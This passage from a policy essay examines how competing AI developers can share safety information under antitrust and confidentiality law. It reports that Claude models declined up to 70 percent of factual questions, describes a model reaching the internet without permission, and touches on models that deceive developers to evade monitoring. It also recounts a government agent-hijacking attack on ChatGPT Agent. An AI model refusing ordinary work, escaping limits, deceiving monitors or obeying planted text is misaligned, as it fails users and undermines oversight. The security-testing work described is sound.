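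Before a joint delay, the companies must send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. The notice stays confidential. The companies do not need the department's approval, and the bill sets neither a waiting period nor a maximum length for the delay. The sponsors' summary is slightly misleading because it mentions notice before "any coordinated action", but the bill requires notice only for delays and other limits.

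The bill's exemption for sharing information and assistance does not cover price-fixing, market division, monopolization, boycotts or the exchange of price or cost information. These exclusions do not apply to the part of the exemption on delays. Private plaintiffs can still sue over anything outside the exemption. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop an action if the companies fail to prove their defence. Even if they succeed, the Attorney General can get an injunction by showing that their conduct is reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

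| What Firm A and Firm B do | Current US law | July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange a jailbreak and a test for it | Low risk | Exempt if it concerns a covered risk |
| Exchange release dates | High risk | Exempt only if done exclusively to reduce a covered risk |
| Agree that both will delay a release | Possibly illegal per se | Exempt after notice, if the purpose is exclusive |
| Exchange prices or computing costs | High risk | Not exempt |

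### What became of the defense-bill version

The sponsors also tried to attach the exemption to the annual defense authorization bill. Latta's June version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), required notice to both the Justice Department and the FTC. Either agency could remove the protection by finding that the companies were acting in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive. For delays, the amendment protected only the exchange of information and assistance to coordinate a strategy. The July bill protects the companies considerably more because it leaves out the FTC, has a court decide whether to remove the protection, and expressly covers agreements to delay.

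Reports differ on whether the exemption became part of the defense bill. The Congressional Record for July 13 shows that Schiff and Banks submitted their own amendment to the Senate's bill and that it was "ordered to lie on the table", which in the Senate means only that members could take it up later. Yet *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured the exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. Asianet Newsable, relaying a Bloomberg report, cited one unnamed person as saying that the proposal had become part of the bill.

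These accounts could all be true if negotiators had privately accepted the language before any public text included it. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' bills in mid-October, when the full House had passed its version but the Senate text was still the Armed Services Committee's. In early December, congressional leaders were about to release a combined version. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) names three chip export measures that had cleared the negotiations and does not mention the antitrust exemption, but this is weak evidence against its inclusion because the article is about chips. As of December 5, the exemption is not law, and no public text shows whether the final package will include it.

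### Does threat sharing need an exemption?

Schnabel and Crane give the fullest argument for the bill. They helped develop an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors, so they are advocates as well as analysts. Their starting point is that no single company has all the information needed to deal with a shared threat. The events of July 2026 support this. So does Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum and testified that the information needed to stop distillation is spread across many companies.

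It is harder to show that antitrust law is the reason the companies don't share it. Meserole also testified that antitrust concerns had made the Forum's members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it at all. This is the best evidence available because it concerns a specific conversation that did not take place. Schnabel and Crane add that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often blame their companies' lawyers. But a company that would rather keep its findings to itself also has reason to blame the law. The same companies have exchanged jailbreaks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. Antitrust law also does not explain why OpenAI's own staff did not understand the alerts they received in June.

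OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and didn't need an antitrust waiver to do so, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable. The talks seemed to concern cooperation on safety rather than a general agreement to slow down, so we can learn little from his remark about what a slowdown would require.

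Officials who have enforced the law mostly agree with Lehane. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division under President Biden, argues that legitimate collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it. Woodward has suggested that the existing rules can accommodate it. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, makes the separate point that existing law already applies to companies that sell dangerous or untested products. A company that has to make its own product safe does not necessarily need a rival's permission or help.

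Kanter is probably right about the law on threat sharing, but uncertainty can deter companies even from lawful sharing. Schnabel and Crane point out that legal review takes time and can discourage busy researchers from asking for permission. Small developers are worse off because they have fewer lawyers and most do not belong to the Forum. Woodward's offer of a meeting would not help an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw and needs to warn other companies immediately.

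Guidance could solve much of this without a new statute. Schnabel and Crane object that guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments, although the Mondaq analysis points out that courts may find it persuasive. Schnabel and Crane also object that the existing procedures are too slow. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion, but the answer often takes months.

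A delay of months would rule out asking about each warning, but it would matter much less if the companies asked once, in advance, about standing rules for all such warnings. The Justice Department gave a similar clearance in 2000 to an Electric Power Research Institute plan for energy companies to exchange cybersecurity information. Another law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees a rule-of-reason analysis to research ventures that notify the government and limits plaintiffs to their actual losses. Schnabel and Crane think it will seldom help with AI, because fast-moving researchers do not sign formal contracts. But a joint AI safety team would need a written agreement anyway, so it may well be able to use this law even if engineers sharing information informally cannot. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise argues that existing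 law gives developers more freedom than the debate suggests.

An exemption limited to information and assistance would still help, chiefly by protecting companies from private and state lawsuits. It would also be hard to abuse with price and cost information excluded. But it seems less urgent than its supporters claim.

Project Glasswing is a consortium in which Anthropic lets selected organizations use its restricted Mythos model to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. According to aicentral, an April 2026 ProMarket analysis argued that the arrangement could violate Section 1, and that AI companies have often exaggerated security risks to justify restricting access to their models. On this view, safety is an excuse for giving members a tool that their competitors cannot buy.

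A company acting alone is generally free to choose its customers, and limiting access to a model that can break into computer systems is an obvious precaution. An objection to being excluded would be much stronger if members had a say in which of their competitors could join. A joint AI safety team could face the same complaint from a developer it left out. The team can reduce this risk by publishing its membership criteria and by sending urgent warnings to outsiders whose models may have the same flaw.

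### Agreements to slow development

The legal argument for an exemption is much stronger when companies want to slow down together. A developer that spends three extra months testing a model may lose customers to one that does not. A recent executive order asks companies to let the government examine their models for 30 days before release, and Schnabel and Crane give the example of companies that would like to allow more time. Each might be willing if the others were, but an agreement between them would restrict output. A company that restricts access to its most capable models to make distillation harder also needs its rivals to do the same, because otherwise a foreign lab can copy a rival's model.

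The companies' lawyers have good reason to worry about a joint delay, which a court might treat as illegal per se. If the court applied the rule of reason instead, the companies would have to get around the 1978 decision about engineers, because their whole argument would be that competition had made the product unsafe. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts cited that decision in November and warned that if agencies started weighing safety against competition, they would soon face requests to weigh many other social goals.

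Opponents also have the most to fear from an exemption here. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a narrow waiver, but Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Ferguson finds it suspicious that these companies want both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, since together these could keep smaller competitors out. Some smaller technology companies share the concern, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. On the left, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The leading developers could agree on a safety threshold that their own models had already passed, then describe everyone else's models as premature.

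Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a formal exemption, although many wanted guidance. The Chamber had asked them about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, so their answers apply mainly to slowdowns.

Kanter and Khan want each company to make its own product safe. That works well for ordinary defects, but it does not help much if caution puts a company at a disadvantage. Regulation in advance, which one of the Chamber's experts proposes, addresses this problem more directly. If the government required every developer to wait 90 days, no company would need an agreement with its rivals, and a developer that refused to cooperate would also have to wait. But Congress has not passed such a law, and a voluntary agreement might be possible sooner.

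The July bill's rules on delays look too loose for that purpose. Companies could begin a joint delay as soon as they sent the notice, and the Justice Department would have to go to court to stop them. Requiring prior approval and a fixed end date would answer much of Ferguson's objection and still let companies act faster than Congress can.

Encouragement from officials does not protect companies from antitrust liability the way a statute can. President Trump called the White House accord of September 29, under which AI companies meet regularly, "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). In 1940 the Supreme Court held oil companies liable for propping up gasoline prices, despite their argument that federal officials had known of the scheme and approved it. AI companies could also be held liable if they used the accord's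 meetings to agree on release dates.

Firm A and Firm B can avoid most of this by keeping the two subjects apart. Their engineers can discuss the flaw, how to test for it and how dangerous it is, with a lawyer present and release plans off the agenda. If the engineers conclude that models with the flaw are unsafe to release, they can each tell their own management, and each firm can decide to wait. Neither firm should make its delay conditional on the other's.

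## Intermediaries that pool information from rivals

Firm A could send its warning to Firm B through a trusted intermediary, a body that receives information from rivals and passes on only what its rules allow. An intermediary keeps holding material from many senders, whereas a clean team usually makes one comparison for two companies and then dissolves. A regulator also collects information from rivals, but unlike an intermediary, it can punish them, which gives them a reason to say as little as possible.

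Six developers that wanted to exchange information directly would need 15 separate agreements, and each developer would have to trust five competitors. With one intermediary, they would need only six agreements. The terms of those agreements matter a great deal, especially who sees the original information and who can stop it from being shared further. These terms differ between a member-run forum, an independent assessor and a government-backed data pool.

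### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that leading AI developers founded in 2023 and still support. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that in March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats, and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorized access to models or to manipulate them, and the shared information includes details of who may be responsible. Capabilities of concern are model abilities that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or acting autonomously.

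Firm A's flaw would count as a vulnerability. In May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw a model reach the internet without permission. That might have qualified as a capability of concern, but OpenAI had no duty to mention it under a voluntary agreement.

Suppose Firm A has a warning to share with Firm B, a fellow member of the Forum. Firm A decides whether to submit it, which is the first and most important veto. Its engineers and lawyers then cut the warning down. In its announcements, the Forum refers to legal and technical arrangements that keep exchanges confidential and protect intellectual property, but it does not mention removing the sender's name. Doing so would achieve little anyway, because the Forum has so few members that a description of a training flaw detailed enough to be useful will often show where it came from.

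The warning then goes only to the other members. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop more general material, including evaluation datasets and guidance on dual-use prompts, requests that could serve either honest research or an attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says the Forum will share more about these resources later but does not explain who must approve their release. A company that disliked the result could send less information next time.

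Some evidence suggests that the arrangement works. While the Forum was still negotiating the agreement, it helped notify researchers at other firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. These were easy cases, because the companies had already chosen to make the information public. The Forum reports that exchanges of jailbreaks and safety protocols have since helped members protect their models. Outsiders cannot verify this, because the Forum doesn't say how many items were shared or give an example of a fix that followed.

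The Forum's most obvious limit is its membership. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are not members. In July 2026, a warning sent through the Forum could have reached Anthropic, but it would not have reached Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's models were about to enter.

The Forum's members may also be the companies that least need persuading. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made about safety, security and public trust. The six Forum members scored highest, each with at least 60 percent, while the average for all 16 was 53 percent. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, because two of the 30 indicators concern taking part in a forum or similar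 mechanism for sharing information. The study also relied on what companies had published by the end of 2024, before the Forum's agreement existed. Still, ten companies that had made the same promises, including Apple, Nvidia and Cohere, were not members, and xAI had not made the promises.

The Forum said in February 2026 that it intended to try sharing information with other frontier developers. This would make its warnings more useful, but existing members might share less because they would have to trust companies they had not chosen as partners.

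### What members share about distillation

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that violated their terms of service. The article, which also ran in Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, relied mainly on unnamed sources, although OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Two months later Meserole gave testimony that seems to contradict the report, saying that antitrust caution limits even discussion of detection and rules out discussion of countermeasures, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026).

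These accounts can be reconciled, because both describe some sharing about detection, and Bloomberg's sources also said that uncertainty about antitrust law kept it limited. One company can tell another that a group of user accounts is behaving suspiciously without discussing what either should do about them. The headline's "unite to combat" therefore overstates what was reported.

One discrepancy remains, because the article also says the companies were trying to stop unauthorized users from succeeding. Each company may have been doing this alone, using what it had learned from the others, or members may have had direct contacts that Meserole, who was speaking for the Forum, left out. His testimony is the better evidence of what the Forum itself had discussed, since he gave it publicly and under oath. But he was also asking for clearer antitrust guidance, which gave him some reason to stress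 the obstacles.

The Forum's caution about distillation is probably a poor guide to how it would treat Firm A's warning. Distillation threatens public safety when someone copies a model without its safeguards, but it also hurts developers financially. One of Bloomberg's sources said US officials estimate that it costs them billions of dollars a year in profit. A joint effort to stop distillation would protect the members from cheaper competitors, which is what worries antitrust lawyers. Repairing a flaw in a training process would not give them that protection.

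### How METR handled evidence from four rivals

An independent assessor examines each company's evidence, reaches a judgement and publishes as much of the reasoning as its agreements allow, without passing items from one company to another. METR did this on a large scale in a pilot that led to its first *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026), which advised METR on the agreements, names the participants as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested their models and reviewed non-public information about what the models could do, whether they behaved as their developers intended, and what controls were in place. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement, the access covered internal models and their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers).

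Under the rules in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR gives an unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which company they mean. Only the researchers assigned to that model can generate or read its answers, and they work in a separate copy of METR's code that colleagues cannot open. METR then writes a private report for the company. The company decides which pieces of its non-public evidence, such as a log showing that a safeguard failed in private testing, may appear in the public report, but it cannot edit METR's conclusions. The public report covers all four participants and runs to more than 300 pages.

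Each company can therefore block publication of its own facts but not of METR's opinion of them, and it has no say over a rival's facts. This is a sensible bargain because a company can show METR more at the start if it knows it can keep the details private later. But companies will approve reassuring evidence more readily than embarrassing evidence, and readers cannot see what is missing. METR could reduce this problem by stating, without giving details, whenever the withheld material would have changed readers' conclusions.

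One case suggests that METR does not go easy on a company even though it needs the company's permission to do its work. In early 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and gave METR extra non-public material to check the argument. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic did not end the relationship, and METR's *Updates* lists further reviews of Anthropic's work in October and November. That is encouraging, though one company's tolerance in a year of intense public scrutiny does not prove that others would behave the same way.

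How an intermediary is funded also matters. METR is funded by donations, has taken no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers. It does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies, which it needs for its research, so they could still hurt it by withdrawing that help. Another assessor, Apollo Research, announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which pursues a stated public purpose but may also make a profit, two months after its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) set out how it handles sensitive information. An assessor that sells its services to developers will need stronger safeguards against the pressure to please them.

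METR's design has a serious gap for Firm A's purposes. If METR's researchers found the flaw in Firm A's model, they, like the contractor's tester, couldn't warn Firm B unless Firm A consented. A better contract would let the assessor test every client's model for any serious flaw it finds in one of them, without revealing where it first found the flaw. Firm B might guess the source from the timing, but it would at least know about the flaw.

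### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, without an intermediary. Each company relaxed some of the usual external safeguards so that the other's testers could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies shared their results with each other before publication to avoid misunderstandings, then published separate reports in August.

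In the exchange, OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to go along with simulated requests for dangerous help. Each company had developed tests that the other lacked, and skilled engineers could discuss the results directly with the people who had built the models.

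However, neither company had to reveal much. The models were already on sale, so the testers learned nothing about unreleased products, and they did not see the training records that might explain a failure. From a similar exchange, Firm A might have learned that Firm B's finished model failed the same test, but it would not have learned whether Firm B's training process had the same fault.

Shortly before the two reports came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI staff had broken its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still provide access for safety testing. The two companies evidently kept the safety work separate from the dispute, but a more serious quarrel could end an arrangement that depends entirely on two rivals' goodwill. Readers also have to decide how far to trust a company's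 assessment of its main competitor, whereas METR's criticism is easier to believe because it has no rival product to sell.

### How airlines pool flight data

The best-developed example of rivals pooling information with their regulator is the US airline industry's Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started it in 2007, and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, operates it.

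When an airliner approaches a runway too fast, its onboard equipment records the speed, and the pilots may file a voluntary report explaining what happened. The airline removes the pilots' names and makes the data available to MITRE under an agreement that allows its use only for safety. MITRE combines it with data from other airlines and the FAA's air traffic records, then looks for patterns. In the early system, much of the flight data stayed on the airlines' own servers, and MITRE queried it there. Each airline can compare its rate of fast approaches with the industry's, but it cannot see a particular competitor's rate.

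A board of FAA and industry representatives decides which studies MITRE may do and how it may release the results. An airline can decline to take part, but once its records are in a combined study, it shares control with the rest of the board. The FAA sees the combined findings but generally cannot browse a named airline's files. FAA rules also prevent the agency from using data from approved flight-monitoring programs to punish an airline or its pilots, except for crimes and deliberate acts.

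These terms attracted airlines to ASIAS, which grew from a handful of carriers to more than 40, accounting for about 99 percent of US commercial airline operations. One early study of terrain warnings found that crews from different airlines were receiving alerts in the same places near San Francisco, a pattern that a single airline with only a few alerts might have treated as bad luck. The FAA changed procedures there.

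Nobody can say with much confidence how many accidents ASIAS has prevented. The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008, a figure supporters of data sharing often cite, but most of that decline came before ASIAS was running properly. Better aircraft, training and warning systems all helped keep fatal accidents at large US airlines very rare for the next 15 years, and ASIAS probably did too.

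Protecting the data can also keep it from people who could use it. In 2013 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's own safety inspectors still had only limited access to ASIAS. And collecting data does not ensure that anyone acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then searched existing records and found 15,214 occasions in a little over three years when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft had come close to each other near the airport, including 85 when they were dangerously close. This information was available before the crash, but nobody was responsible for noticing the pattern and closing the route.

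AI companies could copy ASIAS's rules fairly easily, but their incentives differ from the airlines'. A crash frightens passengers away from every airline, and the pilots who report hazards are on board themselves. Much of the harm from an AI model, however, falls on people who are neither its maker nor its customers, as happened with Hugging Face. Developers also compete on what their models can do, which a detailed account of a dangerous behaviour may reveal, whereas the speed of an anonymous landing reveals nothing about the fares, routes and service on which airlines compete.

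Airlines' data are also easier to combine than AI developers' data. Many carriers fly the same types of aircraft with similar recorders, so MITRE can count the same event in the same way across millions of flights. Developers train different models in different ways, and the most important incident may have happened only once. Deleting the carrier's name makes a landing record reasonably anonymous among 40 airlines, but with six developers it would often be obvious whose model was involved.

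The airlines also had a regulator that could inspect and punish them whether or not they joined, so its promise not to use their voluntary data against them was valuable. No US agency has comparable powers over frontier developers, so an AI pool would have less to offer in return for companies' data. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a center where AI companies could share and analyze information on threats. Meserole argues that the government should build on existing channels, since trusted relationships take time to develop. He runs one of those channels, but the history of ASIAS supports his argument. The airlines had collected their own flight data and safety reports for years before they agreed to pool them.

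### Keeping one client's data from another

A contractor that tests models for several developers becomes an intermediary, even if no one intended it. In the hypothetical case, the tester knows something about both Firm A and Firm B, and its first duty is to keep each firm's information separate. It can do this with a firewall, a set of rules and technical barriers that prevent staff who work for one client from seeing another's information.

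METR's firewall shows how much detail this requires. It has six levels of confidentiality, which staff mark on documents and chat channels so that nobody has to remember them. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns staff that a meeting title on a room display can reveal a secret. A denial can too, because if a tester readily says they have no access to one company's new model but refuses to answer about another's, the listener can probably infer that they have access to the second. Staff also avoid broad claims, such as that no developer is close to some capability, because someone with access to several unreleased models would have to draw on all of them to make such a claim.

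US procurement law has dealt with similar conflicts for decades. A contractor that advises an agency may need to see other companies' proprietary data. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which the government has been rewriting since 2025, has traditionally required the contractor to sign agreements with those companies to protect the data and use it only for the purpose they supplied it for, and the agency's contracting officer to obtain copies. An agency that asked a contractor to compare Firm A's and Firm B's models could follow the same procedure.

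The law distinguishes three kinds of organizational conflict of interest, and a firewall works better against some than others. Unequal access to information arises when a contractor learns secrets on one government job that would help it win another. A firewall can solve this if the people who write the second bid have never seen the secrets. Biased ground rules arise when a contractor helps write the requirements for a contract it hopes to win. The agency will usually bar it from bidding, because separating staff afterwards cannot undo requirements that already favour the company.

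Impaired objectivity arises when a contractor has to judge its own work or that of someone whose success would benefit it. Suppose Firm A pays a contractor several million dollars a year for testing, and an agency then hires the same contractor to decide whether Firm A's model is safe. Even if the contractor put the two projects in different buildings, its owners would still lose money if an unfavourable finding led Firm A to end its contract. The Government Accountability Office, which rules on disputes over federal contracts, has repeatedly held that a firewall between the projects does not cure this kind of conflict. The agency needs another assessor, or the contractor must give up one of the clients.

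AI companies tend to discuss conflicts of interest as a matter of secrecy, so they may build excellent firewalls but overlook who pays the contractor. The labour market is also small. A contractor with only three people who understand a particular kind of attack can't realistically assign a different person to each developer, so it will sometimes have to choose between strict separation and a competent test.

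### Where the distrust goes

Rivals that share information through an intermediary need less trust in each other but have to trust the intermediary, which can be much easier. Firm A has no practical way to inspect how Firm B handles a warning, but it can ask an intermediary for its access records, insist on an outside security audit and stop cooperating if the answers are poor. An intermediary is also easier to trust if it gains nothing when Firm A is delayed.

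An intermediary is an attractive target because a thief who breaks in may obtain several companies' secrets at once. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its internet-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A small nonprofit has to defend itself against the same spies and criminals as the developers, usually with far fewer security staff. It should hold as little sensitive information as possible and delete it as soon as the work is done.

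An intermediary also can't make anyone contribute. Firm B could join a forum, read every warning and never send one. If senders remain anonymous, the other members may not notice. The airlines have less of this problem because their equipment records flights automatically, whereas a developer has to decide that an odd result is worth reporting. A forum could publish how many items each member had submitted, but members might then send trivial ones to raise their totals. It might be better to require each member to confirm regularly that it has searched for certain kinds of incident, even if it found none.

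Some distrust comes from having to speak first. In 2012, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic described a way around this, which they called an information escrow. People give sensitive information to an intermediary, which releases it only if a condition agreed in advance is met. The nonprofit Callisto applies the idea to sexual assault reports. Survivors can record an attacker's identity, and the system responds only when someone else names the same person.

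Firm A and Firm B could use an escrow for unexplained failures. Firm A would deposit a description of its flaw, and Firm B, with the contractor's help, would deposit its strange test result. If the two matched, the intermediary would put the engineers in touch. If they did not, neither company would learn that the other had deposited anything. Engineers at different companies will describe the same fault in different words, so the intermediary needs experts who can recognize it. Those experts will know more about both companies than either would like. An escrow is also too slow for an emergency. If Firm A believed an attacker was already using the flaw, it should warn Firm B without waiting for a match.

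## What companies can safely tell government, and what government can tell them

If an attacker were already using the flaw, Firm A would probably want to tell the government as well as Firm B. An agency could warn developers that Firm A has no contact with, and it might know who the attacker is. But the government can also investigate Firm A, restrict its exports or cancel its contracts, and it may have to release what Firm A sent if a journalist requests it. So Firm A's lawyers will want to know whether the information could become public, which other officials could see it, and whether those officials could use it against the company.

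### What the law protects

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a US federal agency, which must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, is the most useful to a developer. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. A developer should therefore get that promise in writing.

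An exemption permits an agency to refuse a request, and the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute, obliges it to refuse when the Act protects the material. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be dismissed. Prosecutors rarely use the Act, and a company cannot sue under it directly, but the company can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing protected material. The Act also applies to private-sector staff posted to an agency under one federal exchange program. An engineer from Firm B who joined the team on other terms might fall outside it, so the team would need its own confidentiality agreement.

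Neither law reliably keeps information from Congress, and FOIA expressly does not authorize agencies to withhold records from it. Democrats, who will take control of Congress in January 2027, have complained that the administration is sometimes too deferential to technology companies, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. A company that tells an agency about a dangerous flaw should assume that a committee may eventually ask for the details.

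Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it once they have finished with it. Developers have less choice about disclosure in the EU, because the Act requires those with the most capable models to report serious incidents.

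California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The definition of an incident is narrow. It includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Firm A knows of no harm from its flaw, so it would probably have nothing to report. Even the break-in at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, may not have met the definition.

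All these laws control publication much better than they control what officials do with the information themselves.

| Law | Can officials pass the information to other parts of government? | Can officials use it against the company? |
|---|---|---|
| FOIA, Exemption 4 | Yes. FOIA governs requests from the public. | Yes |
| Trade Secrets Act | Usually, if another agency needs it for official work | Yes. The Act restricts disclosure, not use. |
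| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Yes, and to foreign regulators that have a confidentiality agreement with the EU | Yes. The Commission can fine the developer. |
| California SB 53 | Yes, including to the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security | Yes. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. |

The 2015 cyber-sharing law limits how regulators can use what companies share under it, but it covers only cyber threats, and its core protections were due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. For most AI safety information, companies that want such limits have to negotiate them.

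### Testing agreements and the flaw in ChatGPT Agent

Developers have negotiated information-sharing terms mainly with government testing institutes. CAISI, the US institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The newer agreements allow testing in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. All the agreements are voluntary, but a developer that withdraws cannot take back what it has already shared.

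The best-documented result comes from July 2025 and concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access helped CAISI staff understand how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version. They found two vulnerabilities but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless. They then combined the vulnerabilities with an agent hijacking attack, in which planted text tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time, and it let the attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

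OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute even deeper access to test safeguards against biological misuse. The institute received models with some safeguards removed, prototypes of unreleased safeguards, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. The two teams met about once a week from May to August 2025, and the institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change its product settings, and others led it to retrain parts of its monitoring system. OpenAI is reporting its own success, but it identifies specific faults and repairs, which the Frontier Model Forum has not done for its members' exchanges.

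Google DeepMind signed a research agreement with the UK AI Security Institute in December 2025. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) says the partners will share proprietary models, data and ideas, and publish together. This is close to a joint AI safety team, but it includes only one company. The institute has no power to fine a developer or block a release, which also makes it easier for companies to share information with it.

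### The June 2026 order

President Trump's order of June 2 asked developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. The NSA's director uses the classified cyberattack tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may ask for that decision while a model is in development. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners.

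The White House order requires appropriate rules on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, and it rules out mandatory licensing. But companies can't enforce these protections against the government unless officials put them in a contract, because the order itself creates no enforceable rights. A company could still invoke the Trade Secrets Act if an official published its methods, but it would have a much weaker case if an official used test results to argue for restricting its model.

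Officials finished the detailed framework by the start of August but have not published it. Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose the results of a review, or even that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive".

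Developers may also feel they cannot really refuse. In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to organizations the White House had vetted, a restriction it had not planned. Altman told staff in a memo that later leaked that this was not the company's preferred method.

### Gold Eagle and the September accord

The same order created Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. Its platform collects vulnerabilities found by AI models and identifies the most urgent. It then sends some of them to an older system called VINCE, where the people who found a bug can discuss it with the companies that must fix it. National Law Review points out that VINCE belongs to a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University. Such centers must stay free of conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies, so a software company has little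 reason to fear that Carnegie Mellon will exploit its secrets.

Reporting to the Treasury is less comfortable because the department includes the office that supervises national banks. A bank that reported a security flaw in its systems might wonder whether its examiners would hear of it. When Gold Eagle started, the administration had not said how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) adds that nobody had said whether a software company could tell its customers about a flaw found through the program. Gold Eagle would not suit Firm A's flaw anyway, because that flaw comes from training and no software patch would remove it.

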